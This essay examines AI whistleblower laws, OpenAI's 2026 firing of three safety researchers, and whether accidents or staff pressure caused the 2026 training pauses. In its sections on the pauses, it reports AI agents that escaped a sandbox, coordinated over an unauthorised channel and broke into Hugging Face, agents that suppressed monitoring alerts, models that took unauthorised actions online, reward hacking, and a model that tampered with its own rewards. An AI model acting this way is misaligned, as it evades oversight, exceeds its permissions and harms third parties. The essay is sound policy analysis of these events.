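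In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He argues that Anthropic makes up for this through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and uses competition to make others adopt them. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He concludes that a careful company at the front can make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist.

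*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that refusing to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. If powerful AI is coming anyway, an objector who stays out of the industry avoids taking part in it but gives up her influence. This is a serious argument, and the spread of scaling policies from Anthropic to eleven other companies is better evidence for it than the story about job candidates, in which Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies. But Anthropic has since loosened its own policy, and competitors can copy that change too.

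In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages other companies both to adopt better practices and to build superintelligence sooner. He thinks the first effect doesn't make up for the second, since even the best practices are still badly inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still improve its rivals' behaviour, though less powerfully.

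Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement between Amodei and Zarkesh. Suppose the chance of a disaster would be 20% if Anthropic didn't exist, and that its good example lowers this to 15%. Suppose also that each lost year of preparation adds 4 points. If Anthropic brings dangerous models forward by one year, the risk is 19%, slightly lower than without Anthropic, so Amodei is right. If it brings them forward by two years, the risk is 23% and Zarkesh is right. From second place, Anthropic's example might lower the risk by only 4 points, but it might bring dangerous models forward by only half a year. The risk would then be 18%, lower than if Anthropic led. Nobody knows the true numbers, and a company that wants to lead will find it easy to believe the ones that favour leading.

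Zarkesh wants Anthropic to trust its competitors enough to agree with them on a common pace. He doesn't want it to close, and he gives it a great deal of credit for admitting outside evaluators, moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, and delaying its next large training run. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei had announced the delay on 30 November.

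He thinks OpenAI has made this easier by publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text and tend to fall as models become more capable. Companies could in principle agree on how quickly these losses may fall. Zarkesh calls the disclosure an "olive branch" because these numbers are among the industry's most closely guarded and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He accepts that OpenAI may favour this measure because it would do well under it, and that the measure is only a very rough guide to how much harm a model can cause. Any other measure would also have faults, so Anthropic could reject each proposal for good technical reasons. Zarkesh fears that even Anthropic's own leaders would struggle to tell those reasons from a wish to stay ahead.

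## Whether open letters and legal protection gave warnings any force

Three months after leaving Anthropic, Shaya Zarkesh published a letter under his own name criticising the company. Someone who left OpenAI in early 2024 could have lost their shares for doing the same. Reformers have since won some of the protections they wanted, so it is now possible to check whether companies act on warnings more often when it is safer to give them.

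### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. According to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024), they could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, if they criticised the company or refused to accept the clause.

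Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He risked nearly $2 million in equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, but the threat alone could keep people quiet. Someone with $2 million at stake who saw a one-in-ten chance of losing it would face an expected loss of $200,000 for speaking out, and would usually gain nothing from it.

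Within days of the report, OpenAI announced that it would not enforce the clause. By early June it was removing such clauses from its agreements, according to The Decoder. Sayidali and her co-authors credit media coverage for the change and say the law gave Kokotajlo little protection. The reversal is one of the clearest cases of a disclosure changing a company's rules. But no product depended on the clause, so OpenAI could drop it without delaying anything.

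### What the right-to-warn letter asked for

Less than three weeks after the Vox report, Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees.

| Employer and status | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
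| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

Two former OpenAI employees signed the letter anonymously, even though the company had already said it wouldn't enforce the exit clause. They may not have trusted the announcement, or they may have worried about how new employers would react. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter.

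To deal with the confidentiality agreements and legal gaps they complained of, the signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with vested shares.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
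4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, but they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public until an adequate anonymous process existed.

A company could have adopted all four principles and still launched its next model on schedule. The signatories were asking for the freedom to inform people who might then act, so the fact that no launch was delayed doesn't by itself mean the letter failed.

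OpenAI told CNBC that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. It already had an anonymous hotline and had just formed the Safety and Security Committee. Altman, the chief executive, sat on that committee until OpenAI made it independent later that year, so an employee with a complaint about him would at first have had little reason to trust it.

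### What became of the four principles

The first principle has been adopted most widely. OpenAI withdrew its clause, and Anthropic's current policy makes a similar promise. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, also bars developers from using contracts to block the disclosures it protects.

Companies and legislators have adopted about half of the second demand. SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), an employer must update the person who made the report every month and send its officers and directors a summary every quarter. These requirements address a real weakness of hotlines, where complaints can disappear. But the channel stays inside the company, without the independent organisation that would have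 had the expertise to judge a technical warning.

The third principle depends on how managers behave, and OpenAI followed it quite well for a while. In 2026 Mikita Balesni posted, while working there, that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. His colleague Tomek Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Both posts appear in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI fired both men on 1 October.

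The fourth has made the least progress. American legislators have been willing to protect an employee who goes to a regulator, but neither SB 53 nor the main federal bill would protect one who gives the same documents to a newspaper.

### Who the laws protect

The law on AI whistleblowers depends on where a person works. The federal column below describes a bill that Congress hasn't passed.

| | US federal bill | California | New York | European Union |
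|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | SB 53 | General labour law, with the RAISE Act from 1 January 2027 | 2019 whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act |
| Who is covered | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Workers, including contractors and former staff |
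| What they may report | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Breaches of the AI Act |
| To whom | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or managers | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can investigate | Supervisors or public bodies | Company channels or authorities, and the public in limited cases |
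| Remedy | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs | Court orders and legal costs | Reinstatement, lost pay and legal costs | Set by each country, and the employer must justify its treatment of the employee |

The federal bill would help most with dangers that are still legal. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would count a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" as a violation. Employees would only need to reasonably believe they had found one. If an employer retaliated, they could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and if there were no final decision within 180 days, they could generally take the case to a federal jury. Contracts could not waive these rights or require arbitration. Under the bill, an agreement like OpenAI's could not have stopped employees from warning Congress, although it might still have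 stopped them from warning the public.

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*, but it is much narrower. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people it covers. Its retaliation rules now protect staff with particular responsibility for safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may have to rely on older laws. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still credits it for protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff their rights.

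An employee may not know whether SB 53 covers her company. The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and some of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to have passed the computing threshold in January 2026, and only OpenAI was known to have passed both thresholds. Others have probably passed them since, but companies often keep the size of their training runs secret.

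The danger must also be great enough to cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and her co-authors. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model might escape from a test and break into another company's servers, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026. If she expects stolen passwords and a week of repairs, that harm would fall well below the threshold, even though the same escape with a different target could be a disaster. She would have a better chance of protection under the federal bill, which sets no minimum number of casualties.

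Another dismissal at OpenAI shows how much SB 53 leaves out. In January 2026, the month the law took effect, the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even if OpenAI did retaliate, her objections would not obviously meet the law's test, which was written for catastrophes.

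New York's RAISE Act helps employees less directly. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* explains that from January 2027 the act will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly, and the attorney general will be able to sue those that don't. An employee who found that her company was hiding an incident could then report it as a breach of law, and ordinary whistleblower rules already protect such reports. SB 53's transparency duties do the same in California. These duties may matter as much as the protections written specifically for whistleblowers, because they make more dangerous acts illegal.

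European law comes closest to the signatories' fourth principle. The EU's whistleblower directive can protect someone who goes public if she has reported through the proper channels and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public. But she must be reporting a breach of the law, so a danger that the AI Act permits would not qualify.

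Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced that 22 groups had written to the chairman of the committee responsible for it. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September he tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before a new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to start again.

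A House bill called the FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That could remove some of the duties that an employee might report a company for breaching, although the federal bill would create its own. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, was reworking it in November so that it would override only weaker state laws.

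### Looking for a report that led to action

There is no well-documented case in which an employee of an AI company made a protected report, an authority acted on it, and the company changed a training or release date. The most promising candidate is California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta attributed the attack on Hugging Face to an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That description sounds as if it might have come from an insider.

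But Bonta already had evidence that OpenAI had published itself. The company had announced the attack in July. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says he also used an October report by OpenAI that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and research it published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Neither news account mentions a whistleblower, and as both describe it, the suit relies on state laws about public nuisance and unfair business practices, which don't require one.

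A confidential report may still have helped, but channels that hide an employee's identity also make it hard to see what the report achieved. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised figures on employee reports every year from 2027, which should show whether people are using the law. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has opened a confidential portal for AI workers and urged them to use it, so her office may eventually provide a clearer case of a report having an effect.

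### The firings of October 2026

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had mostly raised their concerns inside the company. They also dealt with outside experts, which was part of Korbak's job.

They were trying to preserve monitorability, which depends on models writing out their reasoning. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a widely read paper arguing that developers should protect monitorability, and Wang was a co-author. In the summer of 2026, some employees of AI companies discussed designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel whose members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

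By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. He then sent Greenblatt a copy with the company's secrets removed. This account and most of the details of the inquiry that followed come from the Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

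Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the attack on Hugging Face. He had argued inside the company that METR might not get enough access. Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak spoke to him through OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

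On 1 September the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began a leak inquiry within weeks, and its security staff called several people into meetings, including the three researchers. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

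The researchers say they got different explanations, none of them in writing. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but did not say what he had done wrong (Indian Express, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the reason was her access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had given her for recruiting and had failed to remove when she asked. She said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

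On 8 October they published a letter to the board and OpenAI's safety committees. They denied being the source of The Information's story and said they had acted within the company's norms at the time. They asked OpenAI to honour its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to keep its most advanced models monitorable, and to continue letting its researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations. The monitorability request is the one that could slow the company, because OpenAI might have to hold back a more capable design whose reasoning is hidden.

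OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement that the Financial Express printed in full. They said the inquiry had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe the breach. They denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, and said they were already finalising contracts with outside assessors. In an internal memo, one of them "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it was sincere. He would be more convinced by clear rules on outside contact and by evidence that safety advocacy doesn't damage anyone's career.

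An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said that the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself, so the only specific reason Wang had reported explains very little. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI has also alleged a "pattern of misconduct", but it has not said publicly what that was.

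### The comparison with Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over an alleged leak before, in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from that team to work on reasoning. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* relayed the story and said it wasn't clear what they had supposedly leaked.

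Aschenbrenner later said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He claimed that OpenAI used the leak as a pretext and fired him for taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz finds this credible. Office politics could also have contributed. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever and appears not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return.

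In both years OpenAI fired people who worried about safety, had taken their concerns to the top of the company, and had dealings with outside researchers. Each time it said they had mishandled information. Aschenbrenner, however, says OpenAI told him exactly what he was being fired for. Outsiders could then compare the offence with the punishment, which made OpenAI look worse. The company may have learned from this to say less, though lawyers commonly advise employers not to discuss dismissals.

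By 2026, OpenAI's willingness to explain itself had changed. The company also had a new hotline, an independent safety committee and public commitments to work with outside auditors, and California had a new whistleblower law, but these measures did not keep the three researchers in their jobs.

### What outsiders cannot establish

Nobody outside the inquiry can say who spoke to The Information. The three researchers deny it, and so does Greenblatt. Disappearing messages prove very little, since people use them both to hide leaks and to protect ordinary conversations. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Outsiders also can't judge the further breach of trust without knowing what it was.

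To establish OpenAI's motive, one would need to know whether it would have fired someone who had done the same things as the researchers but had never campaigned about monitorability. Even a full account of the researchers' conduct wouldn't settle that. OpenAI questioned other people in the inquiry. If any of them had sent outsiders disappearing messages and kept their jobs, the researchers' suspicions would look much more plausible.

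Wiblin thinks the reasons given were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person even though the three meetings happened at the same time. That is a fair inference, but a company that believed it had found a connected group of leakers might also have dismissed them together. Signing a protest evidently does not get a person fired. OpenAI can point out that many of its staff criticise it openly, and that Pachocki signed the petition for a slowdown and is still chief scientist.

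A real leak inquiry could have led to the three researchers without anyone intending to punish dissent. People who work with outside auditors are natural suspects when secrets get out because they have the most contact with outsiders. At OpenAI, they were also some of the most active critics. Balesni said part of him hoped it was just a "badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". His former colleagues may be frightened in either case, and Korbak says some have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns.

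The federal bill would have protected only some of what the three did. Balesni's conversations with a director and an executive might have qualified, if he reasonably believed that OpenAI was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Talking to METR or Greenblatt would not have, because neither is a public authority or a manager at the company. The gap is serious when companies promise that outside auditors will hold them accountable, because auditors learn a great deal from staff who are willing to talk.

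The bill would do more to bring out the facts. Its burden of proof comes from a law for airline workers. An employee must show that her protected report contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. OpenAI would have to produce the evidence it has so far kept private. SB 53 has a similar rule, but the researchers would first have to show that they had reported a danger as large as that law requires.

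### Whether any of it moved a date

The exit-agreement story and the right-to-warn letter changed what staff could say, but there is no sign that either delayed a model. OpenAI released its next model six weeks after the letter.

The effect of the October 2026 letter is harder to judge. OpenAI's November agreement with METR and three other evaluators met the researchers' first recommendation. But OpenAI had said in October that it was already finalising such contracts, so the letter may only have made it embarrassing to back out. OpenAI's research leaders supported an industry-wide commitment on monitorability but did not announce that they were holding back any model or design in the meantime.

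METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had more visible consequences than any of these letters. It came out in late August, and the Journal credits it with laying the groundwork for the first national panic over AI safety. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic days later, said reading it was a shock. METR didn't need a whistleblower, because OpenAI had let it see the logs and assigned Korbak to help. But the report came out too late to have caused the two-week training pause that OpenAI disclosed on 18 August.

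## Whether staff pressure or accidents caused the pauses of 2026

Two events in July 2026 could have led to the two-week training pause that OpenAI disclosed in August. In mid-July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and on 28 July more than a thousand employees of AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. The events were about two weeks apart, so the exact date the pause began matters for judging what caused it.

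### The attack and the petition

The agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can write working attacks on software. They escaped a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) through a previously unknown flaw. METR counted about 1,200 agents that communicated over an unauthorised channel, about 700 of which joined the break-in, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

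The petition had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and some were chief executives or chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the work of building better ones.

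The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the petition's signatories did not ask anyone to stop or pause. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed the petition but also read it as a request to prepare for slowing down later. A company could have let its entire staff sign and still continued training at full speed.

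Collecting so many signatures takes time, so the organisers may well have started before the attack. If they did, the accident didn't cause the staff's worry, though it may have persuaded more people to sign.

### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's announcement of 18 August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, describes several overlapping halts. Immediately after the attack, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or reach the internet. This first halt almost certainly preceded the petition. OpenAI restored a limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could resume.

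OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The announcement gives no dates for the pause. If it began on the day OpenAI traced the attack, it ended around 3 August, and the petition came out in the middle of it.

The largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 18 August. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued during the hold. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The large run seems to have been for future versions of Astra, so pausing it would not have delayed the first version.

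On 7 August OpenAI said that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher threshold in its Preparedness Framework. It slowed work on the model and told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack.

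OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)), so the decision of 7 August could have delayed the release by at most 27 days. The delay may have been much shorter, since Astra had no public release date and may not have been ready in early August.

OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the attack, the evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in its internal research. It did not mention the petition or its staff's objections. The word "pacing" in the title may come from the petition, but that would show very little influence.

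Some of the new controls will keep slowing OpenAI after the pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model run takes about 20% as much computing power as the run itself. A research team with 120 chips would therefore need 20 of them to monitor runs on the other 100, losing a sixth of its capacity. That could eventually set research back more than a two-week halt, unless OpenAI makes monitoring more efficient or buys more chips.

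### Anthropic's partial pause

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

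Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported on 31 August that the company had paused outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. The company had also paused training for several weeks in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

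Anthropic told Axios that the training pauses gave it time to set up real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Unlike the pauses, this move does not appear to have been a response to the accidents, because Anthropic says it was part of an effort that began in early April, more than three months before the company reported them.

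### The September essays and OpenAI's second pause

On 6 September, three days after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay calling for extreme caution. He recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results in training reasoning models convinced him he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He now thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Next Web, in *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, found this odd from the head of research at "the company shipping fastest". Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards.

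Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September, warning that AI could kill everyone. On 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the evaluator proposal, the only one it could carry out by itself. Coxon's resignation probably didn't prompt the plan, since Amodei would have had only three days to write it.

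On 20 September a model in training at OpenAI got past the company's network restrictions, despite hardening work over the summer. For 11 days, OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the halt followed disclosures that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions, for instance by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

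OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during this halt, on 28 September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Customers therefore got an improved Astra 17 to 47 days after the planned release, depending on the October date OpenAI had intended.

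### What stopped and what continued

| Company | What stopped | For how long | What continued | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | From July, with some runs resuming fairly quickly | Runs without such tools | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller runs, other research, products | The attack, Astra's abilities, rapid research progress |
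| OpenAI | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs and evaluations | Stronger evidence of safety needed first |
| OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | 7 August to 3 September at most | Astra work that met the new security rules | Possible Critical cyber abilities |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and cyber tests | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Lower-risk training | Unauthorised actions by Claude models |
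| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | Work on less capable models | A model got past network restrictions |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | Earlier models stayed on sale | Too much unauthorised behaviour |

Both companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay and two days into OpenAI's second halt. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, twelve days before GPT-6.2 Astra.

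The pauses could still have been real despite these releases, because a company can test and sell a finished model while it pauses training on the next one. A halt in training during August may not affect releases until months later. But of the interruptions in the table, only the delays to the two Astra models kept a product from customers for a period that outsiders can even roughly estimate.

### Accidents explain the timing best

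The order of events strongly suggests that accidents caused the summer pauses. OpenAI stopped its riskiest research runs as soon as it learned of the attack, before the petition came out. Anthropic's pause followed its own incidents, which it found only because OpenAI had disclosed one. OpenAI's September halt came straight after another escape. Coxon's resignation can't have caused either company's summer pause, because both pauses had been announced by the time he left.

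The way the pauses ended also fits accidents better than staff pressure. OpenAI let research jobs resume section by section once they met the new security rules, and Anthropic reopened training environments after installing its monitoring. A company that had stopped mainly to satisfy its staff would have had more reason to consult them about when to restart, and neither company described doing so.

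Accidents also gave management evidence that staff could not provide. After analysing its incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. A safety researcher calling for a halt in June would have had to argue against reassuring test results, but by August she could have pointed to real break-ins. In the decision rule set out earlier, the accidents raised management's estimate of how much harm waiting would prevent, while what the company would lose by waiting stayed much the same.

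Staff may still have made the pauses longer. OpenAI kept its large run on hold for at least ten days after announcing that the two-week pause was over, to gather more evidence of alignment. Someone inside must have argued for that standard, but the public record doesn't show who, or whether anyone in management resisted.

### Slowdowns without an accident

An accident can't explain every slowdown, because Anthropic had slowed parts of its work months earlier. In February it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards without doing the task properly. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" even when nobody had mentioned one. It had also learned to pile on disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

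In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. Engineers had been producing new environments faster than the company could vet them. Anthropic had also found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze the company flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults and put them back only after fixing them.

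Anthropic later tested what such faults can do by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating, then putting it through simulated security tests. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated systems belonging to other organisations, and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's released models did nothing as severe in the same tests. The results support the company's belief that the April freeze prevented worse accidents, though Anthropic ran the experiment itself, on its own models.

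The security effort that began in April is an even clearer case of staff getting their way. Anthropic says its security team directed a company-wide push that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Researchers left pre-training and reinforcement learning for a time to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The security team had management's support, without a petition or a scandal.

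Staff found a problem and the company let them stop work to fix it, so it is hard to call any of this dissent. The same may be true of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press wrote that OpenAI had delayed the model over security concerns "voiced by its researchers", which credits staff more directly than any other account of the 2026 pauses. But if the researchers reported poor test results and their managers agreed at once, nobody had to overrule anyone. Three days later OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, so it evidently didn't trust all of its safety staff, even though it had listened to them about this model.

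Governments had also delayed models before the summer accidents. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into tiers. After that delay, OpenAI had good reason to restrain Astra before Washington did. That OpenAI told the White House about the Astra delay suggests it was thinking about the government, though telling it was also the responsible thing to do.

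### Whether the accidents gave staff proposals their chance

Perhaps staff had already worked out what to do, and management agreed to it because of the accidents. If so, the companies' measures would probably match earlier staff proposals and go beyond fixing what caused the accidents.

OpenAI's new isolation rules are poor evidence that staff pressure caused the pauses. After the agents escaped from a sandbox, the company built stronger sandboxes and cut more of its research off from the internet, which any competent engineer would have suggested immediately.

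OpenAI's changes to monitoring fit better. It already monitored some of its agents and its frontier training runs, but not every run in which a model used tools. After the attack, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded from later testing that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the attack, so it had known how to stop something like this but had not used that knowledge in its own research. Safety staff may have asked for wider monitoring earlier and been told that it cost too much, but nobody has published a dated proposal that would prove it.

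OpenAI gave staff only part of what they wanted on monitorability. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and others had asked AI companies to preserve models' written reasoning so that people could keep checking it. OpenAI expanded the systems that read this reasoning and added detectors that inspect a model's internal activity. But Astra reportedly showed less of its reasoning, which would leave less to monitor. The internal detectors might make up for this, though they are a different solution from the one the researchers proposed.

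OpenAI also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This went beyond fixing the sandbox and resembles what safety researchers had wanted since Jan Leike's time at the company. But the attack had exposed bad behaviour by the agents as well as a hole in the sandbox, so OpenAI would have had reason to make the change even without dissent from its staff.

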